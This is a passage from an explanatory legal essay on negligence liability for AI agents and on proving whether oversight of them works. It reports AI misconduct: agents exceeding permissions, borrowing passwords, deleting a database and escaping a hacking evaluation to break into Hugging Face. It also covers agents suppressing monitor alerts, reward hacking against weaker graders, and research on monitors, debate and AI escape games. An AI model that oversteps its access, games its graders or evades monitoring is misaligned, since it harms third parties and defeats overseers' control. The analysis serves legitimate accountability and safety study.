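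The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in Stone v. Ritter (2006), after a bank paid $50 million because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. In either case they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they weren't doing their job. The shareholders who sued lost because the bank's directors had a reasonable compliance system, even though it had failed.

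Such a claim survived a motion to dismiss in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of listeria in the company's plants, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety, and had no procedure for bringing such reports to its attention. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed various food safety regulations. The court replied, in effect, that following them did not show what the board had done to oversee the company's most important risk.

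If a company sells AI agents and its board never asks how often they exceed their permissions, that board would resemble Blue Bell's. A board that receives a thin report once a year is probably safe from liability. After Russian hackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds software used by thousands of organisations, shareholders alleged that the company's board had not discussed cybersecurity for well over a year. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022 because the directors had delegated cybersecurity oversight to committees, even if the committees did it badly, and the shareholders had not shown bad faith. The shareholders' case was also weaker because the company had not broken any specific cybersecurity law. Shareholders of a large AI developer might now do better on that point, because California's SB 53 makes it unlawful for such a company to disregard its own published safety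 framework.

These claims wouldn't help the bookseller, because shareholders bring them on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. She also doesn't need to prove bad faith to sue for negligence. Directors who honestly believed that one annual report was enough would probably defeat the shareholders' claim, but the company could still be negligent towards her if a careful company would have read the agent's logs every week.

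## How would a victim prove that better oversight would have prevented the harm?

Even if the bookseller proves that a careful company would have read the agent's logs every week, she must also prove factual cause, which means showing that weekly checks would probably have kept her shop dry. If the agent had been borrowing passwords for a month, she has a good argument. If it borrowed its first password on the night of the flood, a weekly check would have found nothing in time, and her claim would fail however careless the company was.

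### Choosing the precaution

Her case depends heavily on which precaution she says the company left out. "Better supervision" is too vague for anyone to say what it would have changed. An alarm on the night manager's phone is specific, but it helps her only if the alarm would have gone off, the manager would have seen it, he would have restarted the pump, and the pump would have kept up with the rain. If each step had an 85 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four would be 52 per cent, just over the 50 per cent she has to exceed. At 80 per cent each, it would be 41 per cent, and she would lose. Jurors rarely multiply like this, but the company's lawyer will look for the weakest step. A switch that starts the pump automatically involves fewer steps, so her lawyer would do better to base her case on that.

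She could also argue that the company should not have run the agent at night at all. Causation is then easy to prove, but breach is much harder. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks courts can accept this kind of argument against AI developers. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

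Gabriel Weil believes that many claims against developers will fail because victims can't prove factual cause. Suppose a developer carelessly skipped a round of safety tests, and its model later gave someone dangerous advice. The victim must show what the tests would have found, and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Proving this may be very difficult, because nobody can trace how the model produced the advice. Weil concludes that developers should be liable without proof of carelessness.

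Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the rules for proving causation when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. One example is Zuchowicz v. United States (1998). A navy hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her husband had to show that the extra dose, and not just the drug, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, the court may infer that the negligence caused it.

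Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970) is closer to AI oversight. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the sign California required at pools without one. Nobody saw them die. The state's supreme court made the motel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. An AI agent running with no monitor and no logs raises much the same problem, since those precautions would also have provided evidence of what happened.

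Claimants can't count on this leniency. According to the American Law Institute's Restatement, many courts grant it when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear, especially if the claimant has gathered all the evidence she reasonably could. A claimant who had the agent's logs but never asked an expert to examine them would not deserve much leniency.

### A reviewer who catches 40 per cent

Because a victim must prove that a precaution would probably have worked, a company may owe nothing for omitting oversight that catches fewer than half of errors. In the cold-store example, human reviewers caught 40 per cent of serious errors, and with the more expensive food a company without a monitor was careless not to employ them. But each customer whose food spoiled can show only a 40 per cent chance that a reviewer would have saved it, so every customer loses, even though the company's carelessness caused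 40 per cent of the damage. If the company had instead left out a monitor that catches 60 per cent of errors, every customer would win, including those whose food spoiled because of errors the monitor would have missed.

Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, even if they can't prove that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. If a late diagnosis cuts a patient's chance of survival from 40 per cent to 10, the doctor pays for the lost 30 percentage points. Courts have rarely extended the idea beyond medicine, and in Gregg v Scott (2005) the House of Lords refused to adopt it for personal injury even in a medical case.

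A victim can get better evidence when the missing safeguard is software, because an expert can run the monitor on the logs from the accident. A monitor with a general detection rate of only 40 per cent may still flag this particular action every time. If the monitor is an AI model whose answers vary, the expert can run it a hundred times and report how often it raised an alert, such as 83 times. Hand could only guess what an absent bargee would have noticed. An expert can't rerun a human reviewer's decision either, and a reviewer who knows about the flood will sincerely say that she would have stopped the agent.

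### When the records are missing

This kind of test needs complete logs of what the agent did, which alerts reached people, and what those people did next. A claimant can demand these logs in discovery, but they may be gone by then.

In American federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to keep electronic records once it can expect a lawsuit. If it carelessly loses irreplaceable records and the loss hurts the other side's case, the judge may order a proportionate remedy, such as letting that side tell the jury about the loss. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records before telling jurors to assume they were unfavourable or deciding the case against the company.

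A company that automatically deletes its logs after seven days, before anyone has complained, has probably broken no rule about evidence, and a company that never kept logs had none to destroy. The claimant can argue that keeping no logs was careless, but that doesn't prove that logs would have prevented the flood. Her best answer is the reasoning in Haft, which would count the uncertainty against the company because the company created it.

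### Knowing how it ended

Logs also create a problem for defendants, because courts read them knowing that the harm occurred. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge a town's decision not to pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who judged the decision in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. A majority of those who were told that the flood had happened called the same decision negligent. Telling them to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

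Hindsight affects judgments about cause as well as breach. Once jurors know that the agent flooded a shop, the one alert about a borrowed password looks impossible to miss, though it may have been easy to overlook among that month's 10,000 false alarms. A fair defence would show jurors the whole queue as the staff saw it. An expert who tests a monitor on a record of the accident should also have to say how many harmless actions it flags on an ordinary night, because a monitor that flags everything would have caught any accident.

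### When the accident is the evidence

Sometimes a claimant doesn't know what the company did wrong. In Byrne v Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool and hit a man walking past. He couldn't say why it fell, but the court held that barrels don't normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so the flour dealer had to explain. Lawyers call this principle res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In most American states, it lets the jury infer carelessness but doesn't require it to.

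One traditional version of res ipsa loquitur, the doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, requires that the defendant had exclusive control of the cause of the harm. That is hard to apply to an AI agent with a developer, a deployer and a cloud provider. The newer version in the Restatement (Third) applies when accidents of this type ordinarily happen because of negligence by the class of people the defendant belongs to. Ramakrishnan prefers it for AI because control is a poor way to tell careless developers from careful ones.

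The newer version depends on how common careless companies are and how much more often they have accidents than careful ones. Suppose ten out of 100 developers are careless, and each year one careful developer in a hundred has an agent that steals from a stranger. If carelessness makes a theft ten times as likely, about 53 per cent of thefts come from careless developers, and the inference is just about sound. If it makes a theft only five times as likely, the figure falls to 36 per cent. Nobody has reliable numbers of this kind for AI agents, whereas everyone could rely on experience for barrels.

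### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes a more specific rule, under which the claimant would reach the jury without further evidence of breach if an AI model's conduct closely resembled a serious crime or intentional wrong by a person, such as theft, or violated a clear expectation of safety. The jury could still find for the developer, which could defend itself by showing how carefully it had tested the model. He also considers a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

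Many states already let plaintiffs rely on an obvious malfunction instead of proving a specific defect in a product, and European product liability law lets courts presume both defect and cause in some cases. Ramakrishnan would extend this approach to negligence, partly because claimants may struggle to find experts. Many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them, or used to and still own shares. Outside evaluators depend on the same companies for access.

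Ramakrishnan also responds to scholars who value negligence trials because they reveal how companies behave. These scholars object that claimants may stop investigating if they no longer have to prove fault. He answers that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits everyone else. Claimants would also still have a reason to investigate, since proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, has accused OpenAI of rushing the model's release over the objections of safety staff.

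The rule would help the bookseller, at least against the developer. An agent that takes a contractor's password from an old mailbox and uses it on a pump has done something very like computer hacking. If the agent had instead misread the weather forecast and switched off a pump it was allowed to control, the flood would be just as bad, but the agent's conduct would look like a mistake. She would then have to argue that people clearly expect an agent to leave flood pumps running.

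The inference behind the rule is weaker than it appears for agents that work on a huge scale. Suppose a developer tests thoroughly and releases an agent that steals once in every 100 million tasks. At a billion tasks a year, it will steal about ten times. Each theft looks outrageous but is weak evidence of whether the developer was careful. There is still good reason to let the case go ahead, because only the developer has the test results. The milder version of the rule gives the developer a strong reason to produce them and leaves the jury free to believe them. The stronger version would make a developer pay whenever the evidence was evenly balanced, which is harder to justify if careful developers' agents also steal.

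### Does liability discourage companies from looking?

Ramakrishnan warns that tort law gives developers a reason not to investigate the dangers of their own models. A company's findings can help prove what caused an injury and what the company knew, and that knowledge can expose it to punitive damages. In his example, a developer is choosing how to release a model that criminals might use for cyberattacks. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may show that an attacker used it. But victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used if the developer lets anyone download it, so the more dangerous choice can bring less liability. Negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury can find the release itself careless. He thinks strict liability would make the problem worse.

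Testing also helps defendants, though. When the Raine family sued, OpenAI's answer relied on its pre-release testing, which it said the model had passed. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would strengthen the incentive to test, since a developer with no test records would have little evidence in its defense once the jury could infer carelessness from the model's behavior. The rule would do much less to encourage developers to look for injuries that nobody has yet traced to them. To encourage that, he suggests legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause, or that don't employ independent investigators. He doubts that any such change would be enough, and concludes that governments must require developers to investigate.

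### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

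| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and then resumed the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | The break-in reached its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it |
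| 17 July | OpenAI, still unaware of its own role, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation, and staff began stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

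At least two lawsuits have followed, and neither appears to be an ordinary negligence claim. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, filed the first on 29 September. It relies on California's computer crime statute and cites the state's ban on arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general sued on 16 November, alleging deception and a public nuisance. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

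Hugging Face doesn't appear to have sued. In July its chief executive asked OpenAI for all the agents' records and $100 million worth of computing, and OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. This section applies negligence law to the published facts as if Hugging Face had sued, but no court has found OpenAI liable.

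Hugging Face would have trouble before a court considered whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Product liability covers products that a company sells or distributes, and OpenAI was testing these agents internally. Negligence law usually bars recovery of purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters someone's database, damages nothing, and leaves the owner with a large bill for investigating. He thinks existing tort law gives that owner no remedy, and he proposes a new duty to fill the gap. Unless Hugging Face could prove property damage or persuade a court to accept such a duty, it might lose however careless OpenAI had been.

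### What did OpenAI know?

If the claim got past that obstacle, Hugging Face's lawyers would first argue that OpenAI had notice of the risk. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission about six weeks before the break-in. The people who led the response on 5 July didn't understand the importance of the earlier observations, but the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. Salomon's executives were at fault partly because nobody found out how far Mozer's false bids went. OpenAI likewise fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the evaluations without putting together what its own teams had seen. It had time to think, and it was testing agents on their ability to break into computers.

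OpenAI's best reply is that these signs look connected only in hindsight. One team saw something odd in May, another handled an alert in June, and a third dealt with what began as an outage. None of the early signs, as OpenAI describes them, involved an attack on another company. OpenAI also responded on 5 July by making repairs before resuming. Hugging Face would need to find out how many other alerts the staff were handling that month.

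OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of the signs "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its public summary it wrote "should have". A claimant would much prefer "should have", which sounds like an admission of carelessness. The reference to hindsight weakens both versions, because jurors are supposed to set hindsight aside. Even so, notice looks like one of the stronger parts of the case against OpenAI, mainly because the company chose to resume.

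### Was it worth monitoring these evaluations?

The burden of monitoring looks small because OpenAI had already built the monitors. Extending them would have taken some computing power and staff time to answer alerts. Suppose, using invented figures, that this cost $200,000 and the break-in did $10 million of damage. Monitoring would then have been worth the money if it cut the chance of such a break-in by more than two percentage points. OpenAI could also have asked, before it restarted, whether any other team had seen something similar, which would have cost less.

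OpenAI could answer that it deliberately ran its models with fewer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. That is a fair reason to leave out controls that make a model refuse or change its behaviour, but it gives little support for leaving out a monitor that only reads what the model writes and alerts a person. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if it stressed the burden of false alarms. Agents in a hacking test write about hacking constantly, so a monitor has to distinguish an attack within the test from an attack on an outside party. Hugging Face would need discovery to learn how often OpenAI's July monitors would have confused the two.

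### What were other developers doing?

OpenAI has the better case on industry custom. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release, so it would be hard to prove that careful rivals were already preventing such hacks. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, similarly said that the attorney general's suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic introduced software to stop models that try to escape their tests, but only after its own incidents.

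Hugging Face could reply that a whole industry may lag in adopting precautions, as Hand said of the tugs. It would also point out that OpenAI monitors its employees' coding agents but not the agents it is testing for hacking skill, so it uses the precaution where the risk is lower. Under Wal-Mart v. Wright, OpenAI's practice elsewhere doesn't set the legal standard, but it is good evidence that the precaution was workable.

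### Would an earlier alarm have stopped the break-in?

Claimants rarely have evidence of causation as strong as what OpenAI has published. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, if it had been running, would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". Staff could have stopped the evaluation well within a day. When an alert led to an investigation on 19 July, they began stopping evaluations that same day.

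OpenAI would stress the word "current". It improved its monitors after the incident, using what it had learned about this behaviour, so the August version might have caught something that the July version would have missed. The fair test is to run the July version over the July logs. Kahn reports that OpenAI did not preserve about 10 per cent of the agents' activity logs. The gap may not matter, but if it covers the day before the break-in, neither side could run the test properly. Nothing published shows that OpenAI lost the logs on purpose, and it may have lost them before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

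Kahn also doubts that this kind of monitoring works well. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, said that the AI models his team used to analyse the logs often missed key details or were wrong. But the investigators were trying to reconstruct a long and complicated event, whereas a monitor only has to notice one alarming passage and call someone.

The alert of 27 June helps Hugging Face show that OpenAI had notice, but it also shows that OpenAI's staff could receive an alert and still let an evaluation continue, so they might have done the same in July. The House of Lords dealt with a similar argument in Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), where a doctor had failed to come to a child who later died. She said she would not have given the treatment that could have saved him. The court held that this would not protect the hospital if failing to give the treatment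 would itself have been negligent. On that reasoning, OpenAI could not defend its lack of monitoring by saying that its staff would have negligently ignored an alert.

Even an alarm that came too late to prevent the break-in could have shortened it. Hand separated the barge's collision from its sinking because a bargee could have prevented only the sinking. A court could likewise compensate Hugging Face only for losses that occurred after a monitored evaluation would have stopped.

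### Safety improvements made afterwards

OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A claimant would want to tell a jury that OpenAI adopted the missing precaution within weeks.

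Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a claimant from using measures taken after an injury, which would have made that injury less likely, to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. Otherwise companies might put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. The judge may allow the evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. So if OpenAI argued that nobody could practicably monitor these evaluations, jurors might hear that it now does. OpenAI would probably concede that monitoring was feasible to keep that evidence out. The concession would do little harm to its defense, because jurors could still hear about the monitors it was already using elsewhere in July, which are not later measures.

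OpenAI's statement about the alarm is harder to classify. Many federal courts hold that Rule 407 covers repairs but not the investigation that led to them, so a claimant could use a company's analysis of what went wrong. But this statement describes how an improved monitor would have performed, and the improvement is a later measure of the kind the rule covers. A judge might exclude the statement and let the claimant's expert test the July monitor instead.

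The rule distinguishes repairs from investigations and gives less protection to a company that studies a problem than to one that fixes it, so Ramakrishnan's worry largely remains. OpenAI did investigate this incident publicly. It identified its own agents as the attackers and invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine part of the incident. However, Kahn notes that OpenAI gave the groups six days on site, limited the scope of their work and did not give them access to the model mainly responsible. It may have set these limits because it feared lawsuits or wanted to protect trade secrets. California's attorney general has since used OpenAI's disclosures against it. According to Boone, he cites its report in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

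Both lawsuits are in California state court, where the evidence code has a similar rule against using later precautions to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. In his suit, the attorney general is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, so OpenAI itself may want to introduce its new safeguards as evidence that no order is needed.

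## What must a developer show before a court credits its claim that oversight scales?

If OpenAI offers its new safeguards as evidence, the court will have to decide how well they work. Developers often make a broader claim, that their oversight scales, meaning that it keeps up as agents become more numerous and more capable. A developer sued for negligence doesn't have to prove this, because the claimant has to prove carelessness. But once the claimant shows that the developer released an agent no person could keep up with, the developer's lawyers will need to explain why that was careful, and scalable oversight is the obvious explanation.

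### Four ways to supervise what people can't read

In AI-assisted review, an AI model first reads the material, finds the relevant passages and points out possible problems, and a person then makes the decision. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on debt cases, in which reviewers checked whether the creditor's documents supported the claim. Reviewers with the tool made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance owed and 48 per cent fewer about the debtor's address, and worked roughly a quarter to a third faster.

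*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found less encouraging results among people who checked the work of AI agents. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The difference may be that a court file usually contains the right answer somewhere. A reviewer's testimony that a tool made her feel surer should count for little without a measurement of the errors she caught.

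In debate, two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers and try to expose flaws in each other's case. A person or a weaker model then reads the exchange and picks a winner. Researchers call this reader the judge, but this section uses "referee" to avoid confusion with judges in court. Researchers hope that a referee who could not find an error alone will recognise it once one of the copies points it out.

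Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them knew much about. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single AI expert, which might be defending the wrong answer, didn't help. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3 per cent. GPT-5.2, acting as a referee, improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but AI referees showed no comparable gain in most settings. These results are a problem for developers, who usually want to scale oversight by using fewer people.

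*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps an AI referee. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model, acting as referee, decided whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five model pairings, cutting the referee's rate of approving wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the referee at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the referee checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer that relies on debate could easily test its own models for both conditions.

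In weak-to-strong supervision, a stronger model is trained on examples of what a weaker model rates as good answers. If this works, the stronger model learns the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to train systems that know far more than they do.

Automated monitoring is closer to ordinary supervision, because the monitor passes suspicious cases to a person who decides what to do.

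### What "it scales" could mean

A developer that says its oversight scales may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

| The developer's claim | The question about reasonable care | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The oversight covers everything | Did the developer leave out agents that a careful company would have monitored, including those its own staff use? | A list of every agent in use, matched against the monitor's logs |
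| It detects harm | How much harm would it catch in work like the agent's real work? | Tests with planted harmful actions, designed by people who didn't build the monitor |
| It detects harm in time | Could somebody have stopped the agent before the damage was done? | Timed drills that end when the agent actually stops |
| It will work on stronger models | Did the developer have good reason to rely on old results for a new agent? | Results at several levels of capability, and new tests before each release |

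Coverage is the easiest claim to check, but a percentage depends on what the company chose to count. OpenAI has said that it monitors 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. The evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in were not part of that traffic, so the figure does not cover them even if it is accurate. OpenAI has also said that most of the unmonitored 0.1 per cent comes from bespoke or local set-ups. If a company runs its most experimental agents on its most unusual set-ups, a small gap in coverage can contain much of the risk.

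SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the coding monitor raised moderate alerts for about 1,000 conversations over five months and tens of millions of sessions. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the most severe kind. That could mean that nothing very bad happened, or that the monitor missed it. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how well the monitor catches problems that employees don't notice, which is the main reason for a company to have one.

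### Testing on realistic cases

Measuring a monitor's detection rate requires planting harmful actions and counting how many it flags, so the result depends on how obvious the planted actions are. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading AI models pairs of research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models missed the flaw in many pairs, and changing the order of the two proposals could change their answers. The paper calls its accuracy figures optimistic because real supervision is harder: the monitor has no clean copy for comparison.

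An average can also hide poor performance on difficult cases. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared AI evaluators with people and found that a single pooled score conceals how the AI performs on items that people disagree about. It recommends reporting those items separately and keeping them for human review. For an AI agent, the disputed items might be payments that are unusual but possibly legitimate. A monitor that scores 95 per cent mainly by catching blatant theft may still judge these payments poorly.

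The number of test cases matters too. A monitor that catches 19 out of 20 planted actions scores 95 per cent, but its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent. If it catches 190 out of 200, the true rate is unlikely to be below 91 per cent.

A court should also ask how independent the monitor is of the agent it watches, since two copies of one model may share the same weaknesses. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in research papers and found that several different models together caught 83.3 per cent, compared with 71.6 per cent for the best one alone. Adding a second model that caught only half the errors would have raised the best model's total to about 86 per cent if the two models' misses had been unrelated. So unless the other models were very weak, the models probably tended to miss the same errors. Each extra monitor also adds false alarms.

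### A monitor that catches 95 per cent

Suppose a developer's agents take 10 million actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful actions, so it catches 95 and misses five. It wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless actions, but that still produces about 10,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At six minutes per alert, staff would need about 1,000 hours a month to check them all, which is full-time work for six or seven people.

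If the developer pays for only 250 hours, staff can check about a quarter of the alerts. If they choose alerts at random, they will reach about 24 of the 95 real ones. If they also mistakenly dismiss one in five of those, they will stop 19 harmful actions out of 100. The developer could still truthfully advertise a 95 per cent detection rate.

The other 750 hours would cost $30,000 a month at $40 an hour and would let the same kind of reviewers stop about 57 more harmful actions. That is worth paying for if the average harmful action does more than about $530 of damage.

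The developer may be able to solve this more cheaply by making the monitor less sensitive. Suppose the monitor then catches 90 per cent of harmful actions, but its false alarm rate falls to 0.01 per cent. Staff could check every alert in about 110 hours and, with the same error rate, would stop 72 harmful actions instead of 19. A company with 250 hours of staff time would therefore be more careful if it chose the monitor with the lower detection rate.

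Even unlimited staff can't do anything about the five actions the monitor misses. If those actions only produce duplicate invoices, a careful company might well accept them. If one of them could wipe a hospital's records, the company should probably have taken away the agent's power to delete records, however well its monitor scored. The misses may also be of the same kind. If all five involve borrowed passwords, and the monitor has never caught that kind of action, someone like the bookseller can argue that the company had no working monitor for the danger that injured her.

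### Soon enough to stop it

The PocketOS agent deleted a live database in about nine seconds. A monitor that gets a case to a person within half an hour would have been too slow to stop it, though it could help a lot against a break-in that lasts for days. OpenAI's coding monitor checked actions after they had happened, and SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster version might eventually check them beforehand. Until then, quick and irreversible actions need a limit or a built-in delay.

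A company can also have all the records it needs and not look at them. In evaluations that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, a misconfiguration left the test machines connected to the internet, and three Claude models got into three organisations' real systems. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a competitor's disclosure led it to search its own transcripts. Those transcripts would help a developer prove what its agents did, but they wouldn't support a claim that the developer detects harm in time.

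A drill is the best proof that whoever receives an alert can stop the agent. For example, someone could have a test agent imitate a forbidden action at two o'clock on a Sunday morning and time how long staff take to stop it. If the alert arrives in a minute but the only person with authority to pause the agent is asleep until eight, the delay is six hours. A company that runs such drills every few months, and records the bad results as well as the good ones, has far better evidence than one that only promises a rapid response in its policy.

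### Will the results hold for a stronger agent?

The claim that oversight scales is the hardest to prove, because the agent to be overseen may not exist yet. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the capability gap between supervisor and agent grows. They had AI models play games in which one side, the "Guard", tries to catch or contain the other, the "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers look for a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault. In Wargames, the Guard tries to keep a fictional AI from escaping. In Debate, the Guard is the referee.

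They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. The researchers gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, then plotted both against its score on a public leaderboard, their measure of general ability, to see which side gains more as models improve. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the Guards gained more, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more, mainly because stronger models wrote more programs that worked, not because they hid the faults better.

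The researchers then considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three stages that each work 90 per cent of the time succeed together only 73 per cent of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of stages, they estimated these success rates:

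| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A referee who guesses is right half the time, so the much higher figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

A developer would fairly object that these are games, that the models were told to misbehave, and that the estimates assume the trends continue in a straight line. The models are also old now. Despite these limits, the paper gives a claimant good evidence that by 2025 a careful developer should have known that oversight can weaken as the gap grows, though it does not show that a particular company's monitor fails nine times out of ten. It also describes a measurement that developers could repeat on their own agents. A developer that hadn't tried this would struggle to explain why it expected its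 monitor to keep up.

The best evidence for such a claim comes from training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems while a weaker model, which stayed fixed, marked its answers. The stronger model soon learned to get wrong answers approved. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each answer, the weaker model's marking stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 per cent with it and 77.3 per cent when training against the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. More usefully, accuracy with the critic held up after its peak instead of declining.

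In early experiments with debate, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers imposed a word limit. They also tested debate only on mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer. A developer could cite the experiments as a good reason to try debate, but it would need results of its own before claiming that debate keeps an agent honest when it handles other people's money.

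Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows that a promising experimental result may not carry over to a commercial model. Nine copies of Claude looked for better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the stronger model achieved, where 0 meant it did no better than its teacher and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thinks the limits of this early trial may explain this. Newer methods may do better, such as the one in *Trust Functions* (2026), which learns when to trust the weak teacher. Still, a developer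 that had published only the 0.97 would have been badly misleading about what it could do with its own products.

### Getting the evidence before a jury

Jurors normally hear about research like this from expert witnesses. In American federal courts, the judge first decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear, using the test from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). Judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field generally accepts it. The list is flexible, and a new method can pass. Since 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has expressly required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

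An expert who testifies that a monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions should be able to say which actions were tested, who chose them, which version of the monitor ran, and how many false alarms it raised. If the expert can't, the judge may keep the testimony from the jury. The same test applies to a claimant's expert who testifies that a different monitor would have prevented the flood.

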